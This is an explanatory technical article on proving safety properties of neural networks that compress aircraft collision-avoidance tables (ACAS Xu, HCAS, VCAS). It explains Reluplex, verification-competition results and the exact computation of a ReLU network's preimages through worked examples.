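# Formal verification of neural network controllers in aviation and the use of preimages

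## Collision avoidance tables and the neural networks that compress them

Formal verification of a neural network means proving, rather than testing, that its output has a required property for every input in a stated range. In aviation, researchers usually study airborne collision avoidance systems, which track nearby aircraft and, in the last minute before a possible collision, give the pilot an instruction such as "descend" or "turn left". The newest systems take their instructions from large numeric tables, and researchers have proposed neural networks as compact replacements. For the type of network they use, one can compute the preimage of an instruction, which is the set of all situations in which the network would issue it. Computing preimages is one way to construct a proof.

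Most airliners today carry an older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose logic consists of hand-written rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in a straight line and compares the results of a few standard climbs and descents. On 10 July 2026, it alerted the crews of an Iberia A321XLR and an Air Europa 787-9 that were flying towards each other at about 36,000 feet near the Canary Islands. The Airbus descended 500 feet and the Boeing climbed 400, according to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), a report on the German aviation site aero.de. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by developers of the successor system, says that TCAS produces many nuisance alerts in dense airspace and that a small change to one rule can shift the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that are hard to predict.

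The successor is the ACAS X family of systems, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to support in the early 2010s. ACAS Xa is for airliners and gives vertical instructions. ACAS Xu is for large unmanned aircraft and can also command turns. In both, the instruction is called an advisory, the aircraft carrying the system is the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is the intruder.

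### From an encounter to a score table

The designers of ACAS X treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard four-part model for making a sequence of decisions under uncertainty.

- The state describes the encounter at one moment. For the horizontal logic it has seven variables: the range to the intruder, the bearing of the intruder, its heading relative to the ownship, the two speeds, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.
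- The actions are the advisories. The horizontal logic has five: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second).
- The transition model T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that state s leads to state s′ one step later if the system issues advisory a. It covers random accelerations by the intruder and slow reactions by the pilot.
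- The reward R(s, a) carries a large penalty for a collision and small ones for alerting at all or for reversing an earlier advisory.

The variable τ keeps the problem manageable by representing all the vertical information as a single number, the time until vertical separation is lost. The designers can do this because the system commands only turns, so it has no influence on altitude.

Dynamic programming then assigns a score Q(s, a) to each advisory in each state. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the update rule, which starts from scores of zero and repeats until the values settle:

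Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all next states s′, the maximum over all next advisories a′, and γ is a discount factor. An advisory's score is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, assuming the system chooses the best advisories from then on. Suppose a collision has a reward of −1,000 and an alert has a reward of −1, and that one second before the aircraft meet, the chance of collision is 10% with a turn and 50% flying straight. With no discounting, the turn scores −101 and "clear of conflict" scores −500. These scores are then used to calculate the scores for one second earlier, and so on backwards through the encounter.

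Correct results can look odd. In one vertical example from Katz, Moss and colleagues, the best action is to issue no advisory in a region where a collision is imminent, because neither a climb nor a descent could prevent it and an alert would only add a penalty.

The calculation requires a finite list of states, so the designers lay a grid over the seven variables and store the scores at the grid points in a score table. In flight, the system looks up the scores and issues the advisory with the best score. The table keeps all the scores, not just the best advisory, because the system has to combine them. Since sensors are imperfect, it averages scores over several states the aircraft might be in, and when there are several intruders, it combines the scores for each.

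### Why the table does not fit

Dynamic programming produces a table of hundreds of gigabytes for ACAS Xu's horizontal logic. Using fewer grid points where scores vary smoothly shrinks the table by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each, but it still takes over 2 GB. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the comfortable limit for older certified avionics at about 120 MB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, reports that more recent flight management computers have 512 MB of memory. Ordinary electronics could easily hold the table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive.

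Conventional compression did not shrink the table enough without losing accuracy. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried folding the table along its symmetries. Their most accurate version kept the best advisory in 99.66% of states but was 813 MB. Their smallest was 173 MB but changed the best advisory in nearly 12% of states. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen later tested decision trees of up to 100 MB, which gave the wrong advisory in more than 6% of states.

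A neural network did much better. It replaced the table's 600 million stored numbers with about 600,000 adjustable parameters, needed 2.4 MB, and changed the best advisory in roughly 2% of states. The best two scores in a state are often close, so a network can approximate every score well and still put the wrong advisory first. The researchers therefore penalised errors more heavily if they worsened the best advisory's score or improved another's. This raised the share of the table's turning advisories that the network preserved from 72–74% with ordinary squared error to 90–94%.

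A single large network was still too slow, taking about 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Only one of them runs at a time, so evaluation takes about as long as a table lookup.

### What the networks compute

These are all ReLU networks, which alternate two operations. The first is an affine map, which multiplies the input vector by a matrix W and adds a constant vector b. If W has rows (1, −1) and (0, 2), and b is (0, −3), the input (4, 1) becomes (3, −1). The second is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Applied to each entry, it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). An affine map followed by ReLUs makes one hidden layer. The last layer is only an affine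 map, and its outputs are the scores.

The system issues the advisory with the best score, but whether the best score is the lowest or the highest depends on the network. In the ACAS Xu networks, scores are costs, so the lowest is best. In HCAS and VCAS, the simplified systems described in the next paragraphs, the highest is best. If a toy network gives "clear of conflict" a score of 3 and "strong right" a score of 1, the ACAS Xu convention selects "strong right", while the HCAS and VCAS convention selects "clear of conflict". Reversing the sign of the last layer converts one convention into the other. The two are easy to confuse, and a proof that assumes the wrong one applies to the advisory with the worst score instead of the one the system issues. The 2016 compression paper selects the highest score in its formula but calls the lowest score best in its text.

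*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the 45 ACAS Xu networks that became the standard test case for verification. The networks derive from an early prototype of the ACAS Xu table and together occupy less than 3 MB. Each takes five inputs (range, bearing, relative heading and the two speeds), passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and produces five scores.

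Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer wrote two simpler systems and released the code. HorizontalCAS, or HCAS, resembles ACAS Xu but fixes the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. VerticalCAS, or VCAS, resembles ACAS Xa. It has nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and its τ is the time until horizontal separation is lost. The VCAS networks take τ as an input, whereas HCAS uses its own τ to help select the network. The researchers also simplified both systems for their safety proofs. They limited VCAS to intruders in level flight and gave HCAS the intruder's position in x and y coordinates instead of range and bearing.

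| | ACAS Xu networks | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 5 (turns) | 5 (turns) | 9 (climbs and descents) |
| Number of networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLUs per network | 300 | 125 | 125 |
| Storage, table | over 2 GB | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Storage, networks | under 3 MB | 442 KB | 103 KB |
| Same advisory as the table | about 98% (earlier single network) | 97.9% | 94.9% |

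### Half-spaces, polyhedra and polytopes

Verification of ReLU networks relies on sets with flat sides. A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality. For example, if x is the intruder's distance ahead of the ownship and y is its distance to the left, both in feet, then the points with x ≥ 2,000 form a half-space. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many such inequalities at once. Adding y ≥ 0 gives a polyhedron, a quarter of the plane that extends without limit ahead and to the left. A polytope is a bounded polyhedron. Adding x + y ≤ 10,000 gives a polytope, the triangle with corners at (2,000, 0), (10,000, 0) and (2,000, 8,000).

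The choice of an advisory has the same form. Strong right has the best score when four inequalities hold, each comparing its score with that of one of the other four advisories. Together, these inequalities define a polyhedron in the five-dimensional space of scores. The polyhedron is unbounded, and therefore not a polytope, because adding the same amount to all five scores does not change their order.

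### What flies and what does not

As of late 2026, these neural networks remain research prototypes. The standardised ACAS X uses the table itself. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe manufacturers looking up values in a table that the developers supply, and they present neural compression as research that will need new regulatory processes for certification. Christensen and colleagues call HCAS and VCAS proof-of-concept approximations. They estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification on a similar grid would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for a single HCAS network. A proof about HCAS is therefore evidence that a method works, but the proof does not apply to ACAS Xu.

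Regulators are still adopting even the table-based system. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, added ACAS Xa to its international standards in November 2022 through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo*. European Union rules (2025) allow large turbine aeroplanes to carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS, and exempt unmanned aircraft. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators recommended requiring ACAS X on new aircraft and retrofitting it to existing ones, the trade publication AIN (2026) reports. A bill in Congress would set up a committee to work on such a requirement for ACAS Xa, according to a House Armed Services Committee summary. FAA equipment standards for unmanned aircraft that took effect in February 2026 include radar functions meant to support ACAS Xu, Unmanned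 Airspace reports.

### Why a high score on samples is not enough

The networks perform well on average. In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision (an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) was 1.27 in 10,000 with the single large network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table it imitates. In a later test with 10 million encounters and a revised table, the final set of 45 networks was about as safe as the table but reversed its advisories slightly more often. Some departures from the table are improvements, because the network's output varies smoothly where the table's jumps from one grid point to the next.

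Serious errors are possible even when the average error rate is low. A 2% error rate over 120 million states means about 2.4 million states with a changed advisory. If the network changes 2% of all advisories but 6–10% of turning advisories, its errors are concentrated in states where the table advises a turn. Many of these errors may be harmless, such as a weak left in place of a strong left. But as Christensen and colleagues point out, a wrong advisory could also steer an aircraft towards the intruder, and the error rate counts both kinds equally.

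The inputs are continuous, so a network that matched the table at 97% of the grid points, or even all of them, could still issue a different advisory somewhere between them. Simulating more encounters checks more points but can never check them all. Engineers can correct known errors at grid points by storing the right advisories in a small additional table, called a safety net. To rule out errors across a continuous region, they need a method that covers all of its points at once, and the piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks makes such methods possible.

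## What a preimage tells that a yes-or-no check does not

A verifier reports whether a network has a safety property. A preimage provides that answer and several others. In *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Matoba and Fleuret (2020) distinguish four questions about a network f, a set of inputs X and a set of outputs Y. They write f⁻¹(Y) for the set of all inputs x whose output f(x) lies in Y. This set is defined even if f has no inverse, as when several inputs share one output.

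- Verification asks whether any input in X gives an output in Y, that is, whether X and f⁻¹(Y) overlap. Y is usually a set of unwanted outputs, so the property holds if they do not.
- Reachability asks for the image f(X), the set of all outputs that inputs in X produce.
- Inversion asks for f⁻¹({y}), the inputs that give one particular output value y.
- The preimage question asks for f⁻¹(Y), the inputs that give any output in Y.

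A network with one input and two ReLUs shows the difference. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1), which is zero between −1 and 1 and rises steadily on both sides. Let X be the interval from 0 to 4 and Y the set of outputs that are at least 2. The answer to the verification question, whether any input in X gives an output in Y, is yes, because f(3.5) = 2.5. The image of X is the interval from 0 to 3. Inverting the value 1 gives two points, −2 and 2, while inverting 0 gives the whole interval from −1 to 1. The preimage of Y consists of two separate pieces, x ≤ −3 and x ≥ 3.

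The image cannot replace the preimage, because outputs of 2 or more take up a third of the image of X, while the inputs that produce them take up only a quarter of X.

In collision avoidance, Y is typically the set of scores for which one advisory is best, so f⁻¹(Y) is the preimage of that advisory.

### How Reluplex reaches a yes or no

Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was the first to verify networks as large as those of ACAS Xu. It searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies in Y. The network violates the property if Reluplex finds one and satisfies it if Reluplex proves that none exists.

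Without ReLUs, the problem would be a set of linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method is the standard tool for solving. Each ReLU adds a choice, because it is either on (and passes its input through) or off (and outputs zero). Once every choice is fixed, the problem is linear again, but 300 ReLUs allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex therefore postpones each choice until it is needed. It stores the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU's rule, and corrects the violations one at a time.

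On the toy network, the search for an output of at least 2 could start from x = 0, where the output is 0. The solver raises the output to 2 by setting the first ReLU's output to 2. That ReLU's input is still −1, which is inconsistent with an output of 2, so the solver raises the input to 2 as well. Since the input equals x − 1, x must now be 3. This value lies in X and satisfies every equation, so the solver has found a counterexample without having to choose whether a ReLU is on or off.

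Reluplex also narrows the range of each variable as it goes. Because x is at least 0, the input of the second ReLU is at most −1. That ReLU is therefore off throughout X, and the solver can drop it. Reluplex splits the search into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, only after it has repaired the same ReLU five times. In the ACAS Xu experiments, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle all the others.

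Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit per query. The best of the five, Gurobi, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks, in which the lowest score is best. Property 3 concerns an intruder close ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its input set X is a box with these limits:

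- range between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- bearing between −0.06 and 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees either side of straight ahead;
- relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π is exactly opposite;
- ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second;
- intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest of the five scores for any input in the box. The unwanted set Y therefore contains the score vectors in which "clear of conflict" is at least as low as each of the other four. At these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so satisfying the property shows only that the network alerts, not that it alerts in time.

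The table below compares the 2017 results with those from the latest annual competition for verification tools, reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Properties 1 to 4 apply to many networks, and each of the others applies to one.

| | Situation | Requirement | Reluplex, 2017 | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
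| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 45 proved |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 1 proved, 35 violated | 6 proved, 39 violated |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead, head-on | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 42 proved, 3 violated |
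| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | proved | proved |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | proved | proved |
| 7 | 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost | Never a strong turn | timed out | violated |
| 8 | As property 7, after a "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | violated | violated |
| 9 | Intruder near, after a "weak right" | "Strong left" | proved | proved |
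| 10 | Intruder far away, after a "strong left" | "Clear of conflict" | proved | proved |

Ladner and colleagues number the 186 test cases but don't name the property each one tests. The last column relies on the assumption that the cases are numbered in the order of the properties. The totals fit this assumption, and so do the three violations each of properties 3 and 4, which occur in exactly the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out.

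Those three networks handle encounters with no previous alert and at least 60 seconds until vertical separation is lost. The aircraft would pass each other long before then, so "clear of conflict" is probably the right answer and the violations are probably harmless. Katz and colleagues also judged the violations of property 2 acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output did not match the score table it was meant to imitate. Simulations had already suggested this mismatch, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

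The two columns conflict only on property 2. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it checked, while the 2026 results imply violations in 34. Rounding errors in Reluplex may explain the difference, but neither publication discusses it.

### Current verifiers on the same benchmark

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. The strongest current tools compute upper and lower bounds on the scores over a whole region of inputs. If the bounds rule out a violation, the tool is done with that region. If not, it splits the region, or splits on a ReLU, and tries again. Before computing bounds, most tools run a quick search for a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the competition in 2025. It won again in 2026.

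In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the 116-second limit per case, proving the property in 139 and finding a violation in 47. Vibecheck's developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that its developer entered as a baseline, solved half the cases. Reluplex, an older tool, needed an average of 11 minutes per network to prove property 3, while PyRAT needed at most 3.3 seconds. Property 6 took Reluplex 50 hours and Vibecheck 8.4 seconds. Newer hardware accounts for some of the gain.

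A verifier is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. SuperSimple is incomplete by design, because it returns "unknown" when its bounds are too loose. SobolBox, another entrant, estimates the output range from samples and can report a property as proved on that basis, so its developer describes those results as unsound. For a safety argument, unsoundness is a much worse defect than incompleteness, because an "unknown" result doesn't mislead anyone.

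Katz and colleagues proved that the Reluplex procedure is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Their program uses floating-point numbers, which are faster but introduce rounding errors. It checks the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

Rounding also affected the competition's rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a violation, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy its limits exactly. If its output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns points, but the organisers no longer treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

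### What the whole set adds

Suppose an engineer has the preimage of "clear of conflict" for one ACAS Xu network, stored as a list of polyhedra. To check property 3, the engineer intersects each polyhedron with the property's box of inputs. Each intersection is a small linear problem, and the property holds if every intersection is empty. Property 4 concerns the same output set, so the engineer can check it with the same list and a different box. Properties 6 and 10 require "clear of conflict" throughout a region, and they hold if the preimages of the other four advisories do not overlap that region. With the preimages of all five advisories, one could check properties 3 to 10 on the networks they apply to. Properties 1 and 2 set other conditions on the scores and would need separate preimages.

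A preimage, stored as a list of polyhedra, also replaces repeated yes-or-no queries. Katz and colleagues measured how far an input can move before the advisory changes. For each of five inputs to one network, they used Reluplex to check whether the advisory stayed the same within five different distances. For one input, the checks placed the limit between 0.025 and 0.05. The preimages of the other advisories give the exact limit, which is the distance from the input to the nearest polyhedron and can be found by solving one linear problem per polyhedron.

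Preimages can also show how large a violating region is. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a quantitative property by a required share p, so that the property holds if

vol(f⁻¹(Y) ∩ X) / vol(X) ≥ p

In the toy network this share is exactly one quarter. If the pieces of a preimage do not overlap, their volumes add up. *PREMAP* (2024) uses this to verify, in 12.1 seconds, that a network balancing a pole on a cart chooses "push left" in at least 90% of a given input region. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) similarly computes upper and lower limits on the probability that a random input from the input region of ACAS Xu property 2 violates the property.

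A yes-or-no check gives the same result for a network that violates property 2 in a tiny part of the region and for one that violates it almost everywhere. The share of the region where the network violates the property distinguishes the two cases. This share does not measure the risk in flight, because it treats all inputs in the region as equally likely, whereas real encounters cluster around certain speeds and angles.

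The polyhedra also show where the violations lie. If they all occur at speeds the aircraft cannot reach, for example, the engineer can rule them out by limiting the conditions of use. A single counterexample is not enough to justify this limit, because there may be others elsewhere.

Finally, the list shows whether the violating region is connected. Two polyhedra touch if their combined inequalities have a solution, so testing every pair is enough to group the pieces into connected regions. The toy network's preimage has two such regions, and a repair that removed only the one around x = 4 would leave the other in place.

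If one tries to draw the same map by dividing the input space into small cells and verifying each one, the cells on the boundary between two advisories remain undecided. For a simplified collision avoidance network with three inputs, Matoba and Fleuret found that at least 5.1% of cells lay across a boundary with 40 divisions per input. With 200 divisions per input, or 8 million cells, the figure was still 1.0%.

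### Whether preimages generalise verification

Matoba and Fleuret write that preimages "generalize verification". Logically they do, because knowing f⁻¹(Y) is enough to answer the verification question for every possible X. That does not mean computing a preimage is a good way to verify a single property.

A verifier can stop at the first counterexample, whereas a program that computes the preimage has to continue until it has found every piece. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, α,β-CROWN typically found a counterexample in about 0.3 seconds. When the property holds, the verifier can still use rough bounds. For example, if "clear of conflict" scores far worse than another advisory throughout a region, the verifier does not need to work out the exact shape of anything inside that region.

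A verifier also works only within the input set X. The box of property 3 fills about one forty-millionth of the volume of the network's full input range, so almost all of a complete preimage would be irrelevant to that property. Computing a complete preimage makes more sense when many queries concern the same output set, or when the preimage itself is needed, as in some proofs about whole encounters.

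A verifier can also compute the preimage only inside X, which gives more information than a yes-or-no check but less than the full preimage. NNV, for example, can construct the complete set of counterexamples to a violated property, X ∩ f⁻¹(Y).

Some properties also fall outside the scheme because they compare two inputs. Katz and colleagues define a network as globally robust if any two inputs that are close together receive similar scores. They check this by joining two copies of the network into one, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they were able to prove it only for small networks. A preimage could also settle the question, but it would have to be a preimage of the doubled network.

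### Guaranteed regions from a single input

A related method finds parts of a preimage without computing all of it. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, start from one input that gives the desired output and record which ReLUs are on and which are off (its activation pattern). All inputs with the same pattern form a polyhedron on which the network is a single affine map. Adding the inequalities for the desired output leaves a smaller polyhedron where every input gives that output.

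This region may contain little more than the original input. The researchers therefore drop ReLUs from the pattern one by one and use Reluplex to check that the guarantee still holds. Their worked example has two inputs, four ReLUs in two layers, and two classes. The input (1, −1) belongs to class 1. Requiring only that the first ReLU is on and the second is off gives the region x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and every point in it belongs to class 1.

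The region is only part of the preimage of class 1. Working through the remaining cases by hand gives a second piece, where x₁ + x₂ > 0 and 3x₁ > 7x₂. This takes a few lines of algebra for four ReLUs, but Gopinath and colleagues warn that collecting every piece may take too much computation for larger networks. They show that even some of the pieces can help explain a network's decisions or break a long proof into shorter ones.

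## Computing the exact preimage of a ReLU network, layer by layer

Starting from a single input gives one guaranteed piece of a preimage. To find every piece, one can start with the set of outputs in question and work backwards through the network, computing the preimage under each layer in turn until reaching a set of inputs. Matoba and Fleuret set out this method for collision avoidance networks in a few short lemmas, two of which hold for any function, one for affine maps and one for ReLUs.

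### The starting set

Suppose the advisory is "strong right" in HCAS, where the highest score wins. The starting set contains every score vector y in which the strong right score is at least as high as each of the other four. Matoba and Fleuret write such sets in the form b − Ay ≥ 0, where each row of the matrix A, with the matching entry of the vector b, stands for one inequality. If strong right is the fifth score, the row (1, 0, 0, 0, −1) with b = 0 gives −(y₁ − y₅) ≥ 0, which means y₅ ≥ y₁. Three similar rows cover the other comparisons. For the ACAS Xu networks, where the lowest score is best, every sign in A flips. (Matoba and Fleuret call all sets of this form polytopes, whether or not they are bounded.)

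Because the inequalities use ≥ rather than >, the preimages include ties. If strong right and weak right share the top score, the input belongs to both preimages. The aircraft's software needs a rule for choosing between them, such as taking the first in the list, but the preimages do not depend on that rule. A proof that the network never issues a given advisory therefore holds under any tie-breaking rule. Proving that the network always issues strong right requires using the preimages of the other four advisories, because an input in the preimage of strong right might be a tie that the software resolves as weak right.

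### Four rules for going backwards

**Composition.** If a network applies f and then g, the preimage of a set S is

(g ∘ f)⁻¹(S) = f⁻¹(g⁻¹(S))

By the definition of a preimage, an input x belongs to (g∘f)⁻¹(S) exactly when g(f(x)) lies in S. This is equivalent to f(x) lying in g⁻¹(S), and so to x lying in f⁻¹(g⁻¹(S)). The same argument extends to more layers, so the calculation works backward from the last layer to the first.

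**Union.** The preimage of a union is the union of the preimages:

f⁻¹(S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_N) = f⁻¹(S₁) ∪ … ∪ f⁻¹(S_N)

The preimage of a union of sets S₁, S₂, and so on is the union of their preimages, because both contain exactly those x for which f(x) lies in S₁, or in S₂, and so on. A program can therefore process each piece separately once a set has been split. Replacing "or" with "and" proves the same rule for intersections. The intersection rule does not hold in general for images. Under f(x) = x², for example, the sets {−1} and {1} have an empty intersection, whose image is empty, but their images intersect in {1}.

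**Affine layer.** Let f(x) = Wx + a. Substituting this for y in b − Ay ≥ 0 gives b − A(Wx + a) ≥ 0, or

(b − Aa) − AWx ≥ 0

The preimage of a polyhedron under an affine map is again a polyhedron, with the same number of inequalities. Computing it doesn't require inverting the weight matrix W, so W need not be square. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (Forets and Schilling, 2023) gives an example in which the map −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2 takes two inputs to one output. The preimage of the interval from 2 to 3 is the infinite band 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1.

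**ReLU layer.** A ReLU layer with n units is not affine, but it becomes linear once the activation pattern is fixed. Let ν be a list of n entries, 1 for each unit that is on and 0 for each that is off, and let diag(ν) be the matrix with ν on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying x by diag(ν) keeps the coordinates of the units that are on and sets the others to zero, which is what the ReLUs do to any x with that pattern. Each pattern therefore contributes the polyhedron defined by

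- b − A diag(ν) x ≥ 0;
- xₖ ≥ 0 for every unit k that is on;
- xₖ ≤ 0 for every unit k that is off.

The preimage is the union of these polyhedra over all 2ⁿ patterns. The union includes every point of the preimage because every x has a pattern, and it includes no other points because, on each piece, the first condition holds exactly when ReLU(x) lies in the original set.

A coordinate of exactly zero satisfies both the "on" and the "off" condition, which is harmless because the unit outputs zero either way. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses the same convention in its proof that a ReLU network is a union of polyhedra, one per pattern. Neighbouring polyhedra share a boundary, which has no volume.

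Together, these rules compute the preimage exactly. The starting set is a polyhedron. The preimage of a polyhedron is another polyhedron under an affine layer and a finite union of polyhedra under a ReLU layer, so the preimage through any number of layers is a finite union of polyhedra. Affine layers add no inequalities and each ReLU adds one, so a piece of an HCAS advisory has at most 4 + 125 = 129 inequalities in three variables. For an ACAS Xu network, the maximum is 4 + 300 = 304 inequalities in five variables. Many of these inequalities are usually redundant. A linear program can test whether a piece is empty, and the calculation can drop an empty piece immediately because its preimage through the earlier layers is also empty.

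One can also compute the same union from the input side by listing the network's linear regions and keeping the part of each where the advisory has the best score.

### A worked example with two hidden units

Consider a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The network gives "clear" a score of h₁ + h₂ and "turn" a constant score of 1, and chooses whichever has the higher score. It therefore chooses "turn" when h₁ + h₂ is at most 1 and "clear" when it is at least 1, with a tie at exactly 1.

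To find the preimage of "turn", start from the score vectors (clear, turn) in which "turn" is at least as high. This set has b = 0 and A = (1, −1). The last affine layer has a matrix W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a constant vector a = (0, 1). The affine rule gives b − Aa = 1 and AW = (1, 1), so the condition on the hidden units is

1 − h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0

The ReLU layer is next. Let u₁ and u₂ be the inputs to its two ReLUs. If both units are on, the condition becomes u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1. If only the first is on, it becomes u₁ ≤ 1, and if only the second is on, it becomes u₂ ≤ 1. If both are off, it becomes 0 ≤ 1, which is always true.

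The last step is to undo the first affine layer by replacing u₁ with x₁ − x₂ and u₂ with x₁ + x₂. With both units on, for instance, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1 becomes 2x₁ ≤ 1, or x₁ ≤ ½. The calculation for "clear" is the same with the final inequality reversed.

| First unit | Second unit | Where this pattern occurs | "Turn" also requires | "Clear" also requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | x₁ ≤ ½ | x₁ ≥ ½ |
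| on | off | x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1 |
| off | on | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≥ −x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 |
| off | off | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≤ −x₂ | 0 ≤ 1 (always true) | 0 ≥ 1 (never true) |

The preimage of "turn" has four pieces. With both units on, the piece is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (½, ½) and (½, −½). With only the first unit on, it is a strip that starts at the triangle's lower edge and runs down and to the left without end. With only the second on, it is the mirror image of that strip, running up and to the left. With both off, it is the wedge between the two strips, which opens to the left from (0, 0).

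The preimage of "clear" has three pieces, because the fourth is empty. One lies to the right of the triangle, between the two diagonals. The other two are wedges, one opening upwards from (½, ½) and the other downwards from (½, −½).

"Clear" is not convex. The point (−2, 4) gives h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2, and the point (−2, −4) gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so both have a sum of 2 and belong to "clear". Their midpoint (−2, 0) gives h₁ = h₂ = 0 and belongs to "turn". A polyhedron contains the midpoint of any two of its points, so no single polyhedron can describe "clear".

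The "turn" region, by contrast, happens to be convex. Three inequalities describe the union of its four pieces: x₁ ≤ ½, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The method's list of pieces is always correct, but it can be longer than necessary, and merging pieces is a separate task.

The ties lie on a bent line that follows x₁ + x₂ = 1 from the upper left to (½, ½), runs straight down to (½, −½), and then follows x₁ − x₂ = 1 to the lower left. A line has no area, so these ties hardly matter. But if "turn" had a constant score of 0 instead of 1, the two advisories would tie throughout the wedge where both units are off. The whole wedge would then belong to both preimages, and their areas would add up to more than the area of the input space.

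### Constant outputs and unlimited pieces

When all the units in a layer are off, the layer's output is constant, which is why the inputs disappeared from the final condition in the last row of the table. Forets and Schilling handle this as a special case. If the constant output lies in the target set, the whole region with that pattern belongs to the preimage, and otherwise none of it does. A program needs to test only one point, instead of building a polyhedron and checking whether it is empty.

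They apply this to the infinite band from their earlier example, treating it as a set of outputs of a two-unit ReLU layer. The output (0, 0) lies in the band, so the preimage includes the entire quadrant where both coordinates are negative or zero. The preimage also includes the half-strip with x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ between 0 and 3.125, where only the second unit is on. It contains no points where only the first unit is on.

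Off units are also the reason pieces can extend without limit. An off unit outputs zero whether its input is −1 or −1,000,000, so the output does not restrict how negative the input can be. For a layer of two ReLUs, the preimage of the point (3, 2) is the same point, the preimage of (3, 0) is a half-line, and the preimage of (0, 0) is a quarter of the plane. *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) proves a general version of this pattern. An affine layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a similar effect, as with the infinite band.

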